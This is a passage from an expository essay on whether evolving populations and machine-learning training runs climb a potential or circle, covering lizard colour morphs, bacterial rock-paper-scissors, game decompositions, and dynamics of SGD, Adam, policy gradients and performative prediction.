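The biologist Erik Svensson told The New York Times that the result settles an old argument. Sinervo and Lively thought the colours were genetic, while others thought males changed colour in response to their surroundings, and both were partly right.

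The finding changes the state space as well as the biology. The replicator equation assumes that types breed true, but a successful blue male will have both blue and yellow sons. Suppose mating is random and O makes up a share $q$ of all copies of the region. The share of orange males is then $q^2$. If a fixed fraction $c$ of the rest turn yellow, the shares are

$$\text{orange} = q^2, \qquad \text{yellow} = c\,(1-q^2), \qquad \text{blue} = (1-c)(1-q^2)$$

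Corl and colleagues estimate from the field counts that $c$ is about 0.64. With $q = 0.6$, that gives 36% orange, 41% yellow and 23% blue. With $q = 0.8$, it gives 64% orange, 23% yellow and 13% blue. As $q$ changes, the mix of colours moves back and forth along a straight line across the triangle, so it can't go round the triangle.

If $q$ is the only thing one generation passes on to the next, a continuous version of the model has just one variable, so it has a potential and can't cycle. Any cycles would then come from lizards breeding in separate generations, because the change from one generation to the next can be large enough to overshoot the resting point. But $q$ may not be enough. If selection acts only on males, for example, fathers and mothers may pass on O at different rates, and then $q$ alone doesn't determine how many sons have two copies of O. A delay, such as a split between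 blue and yellow that depended on last year's mix, would also add a variable.

The models in the 2026 study run in separate generations, and some of them cycle. *Data from the paper* (2025), the study's code and data archive, describes several ways of setting the split between blue and yellow. In one, the split adjusts every generation until the two colours are equally fit, and the model then shifts it by a constant amount. With a shift that makes 30% more of the males blue, the population cycles every six generations. The three-variant model takes 44 generations to complete a cycle, while wild populations take about five years. This favours the new model only modestly, since only some versions cycle and the size of the shift was a choice.

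Plasticity also makes the colours harder to lose, because yellow males can reappear as long as some males with a B fail to win a territory. Corl and colleagues added chance to their models and ran each one 1,000 times for 1,000 generations. With a population of 100:

- the three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of runs
- the two-variant model, with 40% of the males with a B turning yellow, lost one in 3%
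- the two-variant model in which the split adjusted every generation, without the constant shift, never lost one

Too few yellow males would end the balance, because yellow males limit the spread of orange. But the two variants persist over a wide range of splits, which fits the evidence that the colours have lasted for millions of years.

The new genetic findings also suggest how such a game could start. If each colour needed its own mutation, the second colour to appear would have to coexist with the first until a third appeared, but in rock-paper-scissors one of any two types drives out the other. If blue and yellow males already came from the same genes, a single mutation for orange would be enough to produce all three colours.

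### Bacteria, yeast and other lizards

Few other species clearly play rock-paper-scissors. UC Santa Cruz reports a similar game in a European lizard, with white-bellied males in the role of the blue-throated ones. But a species can have several colour types without playing the game. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports that a search for such differences among the colour types of the European common wall lizard found none.

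Bacteria are easier to control in experiments. In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002), Kerr, Riley and colleagues tested three *E. coli* strains like those in the earlier example: one that makes a toxin, one that resists it and one that is sensitive to it. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three strains survived when the bacteria interacted only with their neighbours, but one strain took over when they mixed more widely.

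Mixing can stop the cycling. If the toxin reaches every sensitive cell, the sensitive strain dies out. The resistant strain then beats the toxin-maker, and no strain is left that could beat it. The population stays at that corner of the triangle, so a cycle in which strains can invade which doesn't guarantee that the population itself will cycle.

By contrast, when cells interact only with their neighbours, patches of the three strains can displace one another across a surface, so that the strain at each spot keeps changing while the overall shares hardly move. Someone who measured only the shares might conclude that the population had stopped changing. But the shares no longer determine what happens next, because that also depends on which strains are side by side. The state should include whatever affects where the process goes, so it should include the positions of the cells. A triangle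 can't describe the population because it represents only the shares.

*Evidence for toxin-encoding coinfections driving intransitive dynamics between allelopathic phenotypes* (2026) studies natural yeast strains that carry viruses encoding a lethal toxin. It notes that there is still limited evidence that rock-paper-scissors competition is important for maintaining biodiversity.

*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Sean Buskirk, Alecia Rokes and Gregory Lang, 2020) describes a different kind of loop, which a similar virus helped produce in a laboratory experiment. Over 1,000 generations, each new type in one yeast population beat the type before it, but the original ancestor could beat the final type. The yeast had gained helpful mutations in its own genome, while the virus inside it had lost first the toxin and then the immunity that protects its host. These decayed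 viruses had spread because they outcompeted intact ones within the cells. Of about 140 populations in the experiment, nearly half had fixed adaptive changes in both the yeast and the virus.

Unlike the lizards, which may return to an earlier mix of colours, this yeast never returned to an earlier state. Its descendants had new mutations and a broken virus, and the ancestor survived only in the freezer. The four-line argument therefore doesn't apply, and some function of the population's state could have risen throughout. That function couldn't be a score that predicts the winner of every contest, because the last type would have to score both higher and lower than the first. The loop also might not be a cycle of invasions, because a few toxin-makers in a large flask may produce too little toxin to kill many of their competitors. The ancestor might therefore win when it is common but fail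 to invade when it is rare.

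## Separating the climbing part of a process from the circling part

The lizards' payoffs fail the test for a potential, but an undisturbed population of lizards would probably settle down. Most processes, like this one, combine a part that moves the state uphill with a part that moves it in circles. A softer version of the argument about cycles might therefore say that a process has a goal to the extent that it climbs. Testing this requires splitting a process into the two parts and measuring each.

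### Splitting a flow

The standard tool is the Helmholtz decomposition, which physicists use for fluids and electromagnetic fields. It writes the arrows of a process as

$$F(x) = \nabla\phi(x) + B(x), \qquad \sum_i \frac{\partial B_i}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

Here $\phi$ is a potential for the climbing part. The sum on the right is the divergence of $B$, which measures how fast the arrows spread apart. A divergence of zero means as much flows into any small region as flows out.

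The inward spiral from McLachlan and colleagues, with arrows $(-x_2 - x_1^3,\ x_1 - x_2^3)$, splits easily:

$$\phi = -\tfrac14(x_1^4 + x_2^4), \qquad B = (-x_2,\ x_1)$$

The climbing part alone would take the process to the origin without circling it, while the circling part, $B$, would keep the process moving around the origin at a fixed distance if it acted alone.

*A geometric decomposition of finite games* explains the difference with Liouville's theorem. A flow without divergence can stretch or bend a small cloud of starting points but can't change its volume. The flow therefore has no attracting end state, because a cloud around such a state would have to shrink.

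"Circling" is a loose name for $B$. The arrows $(x_1, -x_2)$ have no divergence, but they don't circle. They are also the gradient of $\tfrac12(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, so we could assign them to either part. The split is unique only if we add a condition, such as that the arrows die away fast enough far from the origin.

### Splitting a game

In a game, each player responds to their own payoff, so there are several gradients to reconcile. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) draw a graph with a point for every combination of strategies. A line joins two points if a single player can move between them by changing strategy, and the number on the line is that player's gain in payoff.

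In a potential game, such as the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, one function accounts for all of these numbers. If we assign 0 to the outcome where both players cooperate, 2 to those where one defects and 3 to the one where both defect, then whenever one player changes strategy, the value changes by exactly what that player gains or loses.

In a harmonic game, the incentives to move towards and away from each outcome cancel. Suppose two people each show heads or tails. The first wins a coin from the second if they match and loses a coin if they don't. At every outcome, exactly one of them would gain two coins by switching. If they keep switching in turn, they pass through all four outcomes and return to where they started.

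Candogan and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many players and strategies is the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a part that doesn't affect incentives. The bonus for meeting a defector, described earlier, belongs to the third part.

### Two contests

The same split works for contests between pairs. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) divide the margins of victory into a part that comes from each competitor's rating and a part that runs in loops. With three competitors, we can do this by hand.

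In the "looped" contest, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 3. In the "ranked" contest, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 4 and A beats C by 6. Let $f_{AB}$ be A's margin over B, which is negative if A loses. The cyclic component is the average margin round the loop:

$$c = \tfrac13(f_{AB} + f_{BC} + f_{CA})$$

This is $(5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4$ in the looped contest and $(5 + 4 - 6)/3 = 1$ in the ranked one. What remains of each margin is a difference between two ratings:

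| | Looped: margin | Ratings | Cycle | Ranked: margin | Ratings | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B over C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C over A | 3 | −1 | 4 | −6 | −7 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 50 | 2 | 48 | 77 | 74 | 3 |

The squares add up because the two parts are at right angles, like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. The cycle accounts for 48 of 50 units (96%) in the looped contest and 3 of 77 (about 4%) in the ranked one.

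Strang and colleagues call a contest with no cyclic part "arbitrage free", after currency markets in which nobody can make money by exchanging currencies in a circle. The dean who sold the academic three swaps made money by trading in a circle. They also show that the cyclic part tends to be larger when a competitor's performance depends more on its opponent. This dependence is the counterpart of frequency dependence in a population.

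### Exact and ordinal potentials

The ranked contest fails the test for a potential even though it has an obvious order, with A first, B second and C third. If a single rating for each contestant explained the margins, A would beat C by $5 + 4 = 9$, but A wins by only 6.

Game theorists distinguish exact potentials from ordinal ones. When a player moves, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff, while an ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction. In the ranked contest, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C predict every winner, though not the margins. No set of scores predicts every winner in the looped contest.

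The four-line argument uses only rankings, so an ordinal potential is enough. If one exists, players who take turns making improvements can't return to an earlier combination of strategies.

The two kinds can differ greatly. In an example from Strang and colleagues, A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.99, and A beats C with probability 0.51. They measure margins by the logarithm of the odds, which gives about 4.6, 4.6 and 0.04. The order is still A, B, C, but the cyclic component is 3.05 and accounts for 66% of the squared margins. For ratings to fit exactly, A would have to beat C with a probability of about 0.9999.

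### Games that keep returning

*A geometric decomposition of finite games* shows that, with ordinary distance, the Helmholtz decomposition gives a circling part even when a single player chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1. We therefore need the Shahshahani metric again to connect how a game splits with how its players move.

Under the Shahshahani metric, the two decompositions agree. A game is harmonic if and only if the replicator equation preserves volume as measured by that metric. This is surprising because harmonic games are defined in terms of incentives, without reference to movement or distance.

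Play in a harmonic game is also Poincaré recurrent, which means that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The proof uses an idea from Henri Poincaré. Suppose we follow a small cloud of starting points and record where it is after one unit of time, two units and so on. All these clouds have the same volume, and the state space has finite volume, so two of them must overlap. If we run time backwards from the overlap, we find points that started in the original cloud and returned to it.

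The four-line argument applies only to exact returns, but a near-return also rules out a rising quantity if the quantity is continuous. Suppose $V$ never falls and has risen by 0.1 after some time. It must then stay at least 0.1 above its starting value. But when the process later gets close enough to its starting state, continuity requires $V$ to be less than 0.1 from that value, which is a contradiction.

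In *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) extend recurrence to a wider class of harmonic games and to follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. Under these rules, players favour strategies that would have done well so far, with a penalty that stops them from committing too quickly. The volume argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to the family's other rules.

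In their results for learning in separate steps, the plain version of these rules can end in a perpetual cycle of best responses. But if players first take a trial step and then use the payoffs they find there to make the real one, play converges to an equilibrium from any starting point. The game's incentives are the same in both cases, so the fact that a game is harmonic doesn't by itself imply that its players will circle.

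Noise can also end recurrence. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) reports that in harmonic games, even the slightest noise makes an otherwise conserved quantity grow without limit on average, and play drifts towards the boundary of the state space.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disc Game Dynamics* that evolution is not, in general, optimisation, because most games have a harmonic part. They ask what use the optimisation metaphor is if the objective keeps changing with the population. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, they instead describe the replicator equation as behaving like a set of coupled oscillators.

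Any harmonic part, however small, rules out an exact reduction to optimisation. But a population can still have a clear direction when the game has a harmonic part, as one playing the ranked contest would.

### Having a goal by degrees

The graded version of the argument has some evidence in its favour, at least as a way of predicting what players will do. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, score games from 0 (harmonic) to 1 (potential) by comparing the sizes of the two parts:

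$$\text{potentialness} = \frac{\|\text{potential part}\|}{\|\text{potential part}\| + \|\text{harmonic part}\|}$$

One study generated a million random games of each size and scored each game from 0 (all circling) to 1 (all climbing). Larger games tended to score lower. When a standard learning rule was run on games from across the range of scores, it rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually did in those above 0.6.

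However, a predictor can be right most of the time without measuring what matters. Suppose members of a population meet at random, and in each meeting the winner gains the margin of victory and the loser loses the same amount. In the one new contest below, A beats B by 10, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. The potentialness scores are for two players who choose between A, B and C.

| Contest | Cyclic share | Potentialness | What the population does |
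|---|---|---|---|
| Looped (5, 4, 3) | 96% | 0.13 | Circles forever |
| A beats C with probability 0.51 | 66% | 0.34 | A takes over |
| Lopsided loop (10, 1, 1) | 47% | 0.43 | Circles forever |
| Ranked (5, 4, −6) | 4% | 0.78 | A takes over |

The middle two rows are in the wrong order for the graded argument, because a population that always moves towards the same end scores as less goal-directed than one that goes round in a closed loop.

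The looped contest is also an awkward case, because 4% of it is climbing but the population makes no lasting progress. The ratings only move the centre of the population's loops from equal shares to one third A, one quarter B and five twelfths C.

The outcome depends on whether the loop survives. In the looped contest, this requires C to beat A. A's rating is higher by 1, but the cyclic component of 4 more than offsets that lead. If we raised A's rating and kept the cyclic component the same, the population would still circle forever when A led C by 3.9, but at 4.1 A would beat both of the others and take over.

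Bichler and colleagues found thresholds of this kind when they blended the potential and harmonic parts of auctions and other economic games in different proportions. Learning failed below a certain score and succeeded above it, so behaviour can switch abruptly even when the score changes smoothly. The threshold differed from game to game and coincided with the appearance of an outcome in which each player would do strictly worse by changing strategy alone.

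### The score depends on how we measure

The score also depends on how we calculate it. If we count players' incentives on the graph that Candogan and colleagues use, instead of the margins themselves, the cyclic share rises from 96% to 98% in the looped contest and from about 4% to 7.5% in the ranked one. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) compares the squared sizes of the potential and cyclic parts, whereas Bichler and colleagues compare the unsquared sizes. On the same graph, the looped contest is 2% potential by the squared measure and scores 0.13 by the unsquared one.

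These differences are mostly a matter of bookkeeping, but the choice of weights matters more. The usual definition of a harmonic game counts every strategy equally. Legacci and colleagues allow some strategies to count for more than others. Suppose that in the looped contest we give opponents A, B and C weights of 4, 3 and 5. Each competitor's wins and losses then cancel:

- A: $5\times 3 - 3\times 5 = 0$
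- B: $4\times 5 - 5\times 4 = 0$
- C: $3\times 4 - 4\times 3 = 0$

With these weights the contest is entirely harmonic, so it has no climbing part. The lopsided loop is entirely harmonic with weights of 1, 1 and 10. No positive weights make the ranked contest entirely harmonic, because A has wins and no losses to offset them.

The weighted definition therefore matches how these populations behave, unlike the equal-weight score. But it also removes the reason for grading contests by degree, because any contest between three competitors that has a winner in every pair and contains a loop is now wholly harmonic, however lopsided it is. A defender of the graded argument could insist on equal weights, but would need a reason for them that doesn't depend on the resulting score.

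### Small circles on level ground

The whole process can lower the potential that its climbing part raises. In rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 2 and a loss scores −1, that potential is half the mean fitness. At the earlier mix of 80% rock, 2% paper and 18% scissors, the climbing part alone would have raised mean fitness at a rate of 0.033, but the circling part lowered it at a rate of 0.116, so mean fitness fell.

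A small cyclic component should do less harm, and a result from Candogan and colleagues seems to support this. If no payoff differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from the payoff in a nearby potential game, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no player in the original game could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. But this doesn't limit how far players may move. Where the potential is nearly flat, the only gains available are small, and following them may still take players far.

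Take a process with two variables and a potential shaped like a circular ridge:

$$\phi = -\tfrac14(r^2 - 1)^2$$

where $r$ is the distance from the origin. The top of the ridge is the circle at $r = 1$, and it is level all the way round. If the process only climbed, it would stop at whichever point of the ridge it reached. Now add a slow rotation, $B = 0.01\,(-x_2,\ x_1)$.

At $r = 2$ the process moves inwards at a speed of 6 and sideways at 0.02, so the rotation accounts for about 0.001% of the squared speed. Within two units of time, the process is less than 1% away from the ridge. There the slope vanishes, and the rotation alone keeps taking the process round the ridge indefinitely, once every 628 units of time.

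As with the clock's pendulum, we could still say that the process has the goal of reaching the ridge. But if we scored the process by its speed at $r = 2$, we would class it as almost purely climbing, even though it spends nearly all its time circling.

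## Training on a single loss

Critics who contrast AI with evolution say that training on a fixed loss is downhill movement on a fixed landscape. For an idealised version of training, they are right. Let $w$ be the list of a network's weights and $L(w)$ the loss, and suppose the weights move continuously down the slope:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -|\nabla L|^2$$

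The loss falls whenever the weights move, at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. So $-L$ is a potential function under ordinary distance, and training can't cycle.

Real training takes steps of a finite length, set by a number $\eta$ called the learning rate. The slope changes during a step, so we need a limit on how fast it changes. Suppose it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. A step $z$ then changes the loss by at most $\nabla L\cdot z + \tfrac12K|z|^2$, and putting in $z = -\eta\nabla L$ gives

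$$L(w_{\text{new}}) \le L(w) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{2}\right)|\nabla L|^2$$

The bracket is positive if $\eta$ is less than $2/K$. For example, if the curvature is at most 200, any learning rate below 0.01 lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero. (In the earlier overshooting example, $K$ was 1, so the limit was 2.) A point where the gradient is zero needn't have the lowest loss, and training from different starting weights can end at different points.

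### Steps that are too long for the landscape

Engineers could try to keep the loss falling by choosing a small enough learning rate, but the curvature tends to grow during training until that rate is no longer small enough. Jeremy Cohen and other researchers reported this in 2021 for training that uses all the data at every step. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run of an image-recognition network with a learning rate of 0.01. The curvature in the steepest direction, called the sharpness, reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began jumping back and forth across a valley, a little further each time, and the loss went up.

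Training didn't break down, though. The sharpness dropped below 200, the jumps shrank, and the sharpness started to rise again. For the rest of the run it stayed around 200, while the loss rose and fell over short periods but declined over long ones. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The jumps reduce the sharpness. Suppose $x$ is the distance from the middle of the valley and another weight, $s$, sets how steep the walls are, so that the loss includes a term $\tfrac12sx^2$. The slope in the $x$ direction is $sx$, which changes sign with every jump and mostly cancels. The slope in the $s$ direction is $\tfrac12x^2$, which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step reduces $s$, and larger jumps reduce it faster.

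Cohen and his co-authors use this effect to describe the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. While the weights are jumping in one direction, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the jumps. They choose $\sigma^2$ so that the sharpness stays at exactly $2/\eta$. The flow then goes downhill as directly as it can without raising the sharpness any further, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along it never rises. Their formula also implies that

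$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\eta}\left|\frac{dw}{dt}\right|^2$$

so the loss falls whenever the flow moves. They call the loss a potential function for the flow, but in the terms used here $-L$ is a strict Lyapunov function, because the flow doesn't always follow the slope of $L$.

The derivation of the flow is informal and covers only training on all the data at once. The flow tracked the real weights closely in a range of networks, though less well at very high learning rates. But the quantity that falls is the loss at the smoothed weights. The loss at the actual weights is higher, because they are up on the valley walls, and it can still rise at any step.

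Gradient descent on a fixed loss can even have exact cycles, in which the weights jump between two settings forever. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, work with a function of two successive settings, $w$ and $w'$:

$$A(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}|w - w'|^2$$

This function has zero gradient at exactly two kinds of pair: those where $w$ and $w'$ are the same resting point, and those where training jumps from $w$ to $w'$ and back. Regis and Chewi model training as a "rod" joining successive settings. The rod's midpoint moves downhill on this function while its half-length moves uphill, and the half-length grows when the sharpness is above $2/\eta$. So a good smooth model of training on one loss may descend in some variables and ascend in others, much as adversarial training does.

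### Training that keeps starting again

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, found a much slower kind of repetition. Their networks combined two common techniques. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, so that doubling the weights before it does not change the output. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

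At first the loss is high and its gradients are large. These gradients are at right angles to the weight vector, so each step makes the vector longer, just as a step along a tangent takes you further from the centre of a circle. Once the loss is low, the gradients are small and weight decay shrinks the vector. As it shrinks, the gradients get larger, and a step of a given length changes the vector proportionally more. Eventually a few very large steps move the network out of the low-loss region, and the process starts again.

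In one run, the loss shot up at about epoch 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The loss never shot up when Lobacheva and colleagues held the length of the list fixed from epoch 150. When they held it fixed from epoch 180, the loss rose once, then fell and stayed low.

The repetition also occurs without sampling noise. Weight decay is equivalent to adding a multiple of $|w|^2$ to the loss, so training is still gradient descent on a single function, and in continuous time the value of that function would always fall. But the function's curvature grows without limit as the weights approach zero, so no fixed learning rate is small enough everywhere. The network probably doesn't return to exactly the same weights, but its loss rises and falls again many times.

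### Momentum

Many training procedures add momentum, which means that each step keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, show that the weights then behave roughly like a ball rolling through a thick fluid. If we leave out weight decay and sampling noise, their equation is

$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -\nabla L(w) - c\,v, \qquad m = \frac{\eta}{2}(1+\beta), \quad c = 1-\beta$$

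where $v$ is the velocity of the weights, $m$ acts as a mass and $c$ as friction. A rolling ball can pass the bottom of a valley and climb the other side, so the loss can rise. But the total energy can't:

$$E = L(w) + \tfrac12m|v|^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -c\,|v|^2$$

For example, take a loss of $x^2/2$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and start from rest at $x = 1$:

| Step | Weight | Loss | Energy |
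|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 9 | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The loss rises between steps 5 and 9 while the energy keeps falling, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. The state has to include the velocity here, because two networks with the same weights can move in opposite directions.

### Noise from sampling the data

SGD only estimates the slope of the loss, so a step can go uphill by chance. If the estimate is right on average and has variance $\sigma_g^2$, the inequality for a single step becomes

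$$\text{average } L(w_{\text{new}}) \le L(w) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{2}\right)|\nabla L|^2 + \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\sigma_g^2$$

Where the loss is steep, the middle term is larger than the noise term and the loss falls on average. Near a level point, the noise term is larger and the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall on average. With a constant learning rate, SGD therefore reaches only a neighbourhood of a level point, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) notes that the size of this neighbourhood depends on the amount of noise.

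Noise can scatter the weights and also make them circulate, even when the loss is a simple bowl. Take a loss of $\tfrac12(x^2 + 3y^2)$, and suppose that the noise always pushes the weights $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts in the same direction. After a push from the bottom, $y$ shrinks three times as fast as $x$, so the path back from $(1, 1)$ curves below the diagonal and the path back from $(-1, -1)$ curves above it. Both paths turn clockwise, so the weights circulate clockwise on average. Noise of the same size in every direction would not cause this circulation.

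In real networks the noise is very uneven. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, found it in only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. They also trained a small network on tiny images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs. After the first 1,000, the weights still showed slow, regular variations that purely random movement wouldn't produce. They concluded that SGD tends to follow closed loops.

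The evidence for closed loops is weak. Slow variations in individual weights don't show that the weights ever return to an earlier setting. The mathematical argument assumes that the circling part of the motion has no divergence, but a flow can have no divergence without forming closed loops.

Kunin and colleagues agree that noise can produce lasting currents but dispute the limit cycles. They solved the equations exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They also continued training a standard image-recognition network and plotted its position against its velocity in two directions. Both plots showed noisy clockwise rotations, at different speeds. When many oscillations have unrelated speeds, the combined path generally fills a surface and doesn't close on itself as a limit cycle would.

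Anything that swings back and forth traces a clockwise path on a plot of velocity against position, because a positive velocity means the position is increasing. So these rotations don't show that the weights circulate among different settings, as they do in the bowl example. When Kunin and his co-authors resumed training five networks for ten epochs, each moved further and further from where it started, although its performance had stopped improving.

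More recent work has mostly extended the theory. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) acknowledges that uneven noise can cause circular currents around level points. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) finds that because training is irreversible, it favours paths that produce entropy as slowly as possible, a preference that is not written into the loss. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the field still needs theories that can predict the effects of uneven noise.

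Even if individual training runs circulate, one quantity still always falls when we follow the distribution of possible runs. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that this quantity is the relative entropy between the current distribution and the final one. As with populations that approach an ESS, we need to know the final distribution before we can write this quantity down. In the final distribution, weights are more likely where some function of them is low, but that function is the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions.

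### Adam

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, combines momentum with a separate step size adjustment for each weight. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed.

In continuous time and without noise, Adam has a Lyapunov function. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) gives an explicit one and uses it to prove that the weights approach points where the gradient of the loss is zero. *Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations* (2024) reaches a similar result for a related model, though such a point needn't be a minimum.

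When its gradients are noisy, Adam may not converge to points where the slope of the loss is zero. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) shows that it typically converges to different points, where its own average step is zero.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose we fit one number $w$ to ten data points, nine of them at 0 and one at 10. The loss, half the average squared error, is lowest at the mean, $w = 1$. Suppose also that Adam has no memory, so it divides each gradient by that gradient's own size and every step has the same length. At $w = 1$, nine of the ten data points produce a step to the left and one produces a step to the right, so $w$ drifts down to the median, 0. The procedure reduces the average absolute error, although the code specifies the squared error. In practice Adam averages over many samples, which makes the difference much smaller.

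When training with Adam, whether any quantity is sure to fall depends on Adam's settings as well as on the loss. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* proves that Adam can diverge with some settings, even when it visits the data in a random order.

### Updates that aren't the gradient of anything

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually want to maximise a total of rewards over time, and they often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of the discounted total is

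$$\text{average of }\sum_t \gamma^t\,\psi_t\,Q_t$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the change in the weights that makes the action at step $t$ more likely, and $Q_t$ is the expected discounted reward from that step onwards. In practice, most algorithms leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ at the front. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked eight popular algorithms and found that all eight omitted it, but only one of the papers mentioned the omission.

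They then asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other function. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row and gets a reward of 1 only if both are right. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly, each controlled by its own weight, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The update is

$$F_1 = \gamma\,p_1'\,p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\,p_2'$$

where a prime marks the derivative with respect to the weight. By the symmetry test, $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$ would have to equal $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$. The former is $\gamma p_1'p_2'$ and the latter is $p_1'p_2'$. These differ whenever $\gamma$ is less than 1, so no function has this update as its gradient.

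But the agent still improves, because the update is the gradient of $p_1p_2$, the probability of success, with its first component multiplied by $\gamma$. Unless $\gamma$ is zero, success becomes steadily more likely, and $p_1p_2$ is a potential function if we measure distance so that changes in $\theta_1$ count as longer. As Nota and Thomas point out, an update can increase an objective without being its gradient in the ordinary sense.

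Their other example is more worrying. An agent has only one weight, which sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in every situation. Its first choice pays 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Its second choice pays −2 for action 1 but leads to a reward of 100, or 2 for action 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing action 1 is clearly best. With $\gamma = 0$, the objective counts only the first payment, so it is $2p - 1$. The shortened update also gives full weight to the second choice, but ignores the 100 that follows:

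$$F = 2p(1-p) - 4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)$$

The agent therefore learns to choose action 2 every time, which is the worst it could do. Since there is only one weight, the update must have a potential, which here is $-2p$. Up to a constant, this is the negative of the objective, so training steadily lowers the objective that the engineers wanted to raise.

The examples are evidence against treating the stated objective as the quantity the process increases. Neither example cycles, so they are not evidence that no such quantity exists. The result applies only to the plain form of the update on tasks with several steps.

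Language models often train on tasks where a grader marks a whole answer as right or wrong, which amounts to a single step. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several common methods then do climb a definite function, or something close to one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $t$, each method increases the average over all questions of some function $h(t)$. The slope of $h$ determines how much each question counts:

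| Method | $h(t)$ | Weight of a question with $t = 1\%$ relative to one with $t = 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (simplest version) | $t$ | 1 |
| Training on correct answers only | close to $\log t$ | 50 |
| GRPO, which compares several answers to each question | close to $\arcsin\sqrt t$ | 5 |

All three methods use the same grader but have different objectives. If the model has limited capacity, one method might train it to do better on easy questions and worse on a hard one, while another might do the reverse.

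Temporal-difference learning, which trains a system to predict future rewards, lacks a potential for a simpler reason. It adjusts each prediction towards the next reward plus the system's own next prediction. If state 1 leads to state 2 and then the task ends, the predictions $V_1$ and $V_2$ change as follows:

$$\dot V_1 = r_1 + \gamma V_2 - V_1, \qquad \dot V_2 = r_2 - V_2$$

$V_2$ affects how $V_1$ changes but not vice versa, so the symmetry test fails. The predictions still settle at the right values from any starting point, so they pass the tests of persistence and plasticity. Nota and Thomas note that this kind of learning also converges in a wider class of simple models but can diverge with more complicated ones such as neural networks.

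### Models that change their own data

A loss can also shift because people react to the model's predictions, a situation known as performative prediction. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the predicted delay is long. If the app predicts $w$ minutes, say the actual delay is $20 - w$. Engineers retrain the app on the latest delays before each new release. If it starts by predicting 5 minutes, the delay is 15, so the next version predicts 15, and the delay is then 5. The predictions go

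$$5,\ 15,\ 5,\ 15,\ \dots$$

Every round of retraining reduces the error on the latest data to zero, yet the app's prediction is off by 10 minutes every time people use it. If the engineers moved the prediction only part of the way towards the latest delay each time, it would settle at 10 minutes and be correct.

Retraining treats the latest data as if they would stay the same. It therefore doesn't follow the slope of a fixed loss that allows for the drivers' reactions, such as the squared difference between $w$ and $20 - w$, which is lowest at 10. The bacteria that make toxins are a similar case.

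### One loss per stage

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage can have its own loss. The model in *Think in Blocks* (2025) first learned to imitate worked answers that divide the reasoning into blocks. It then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning, and the penalty carried more weight as accuracy rose.

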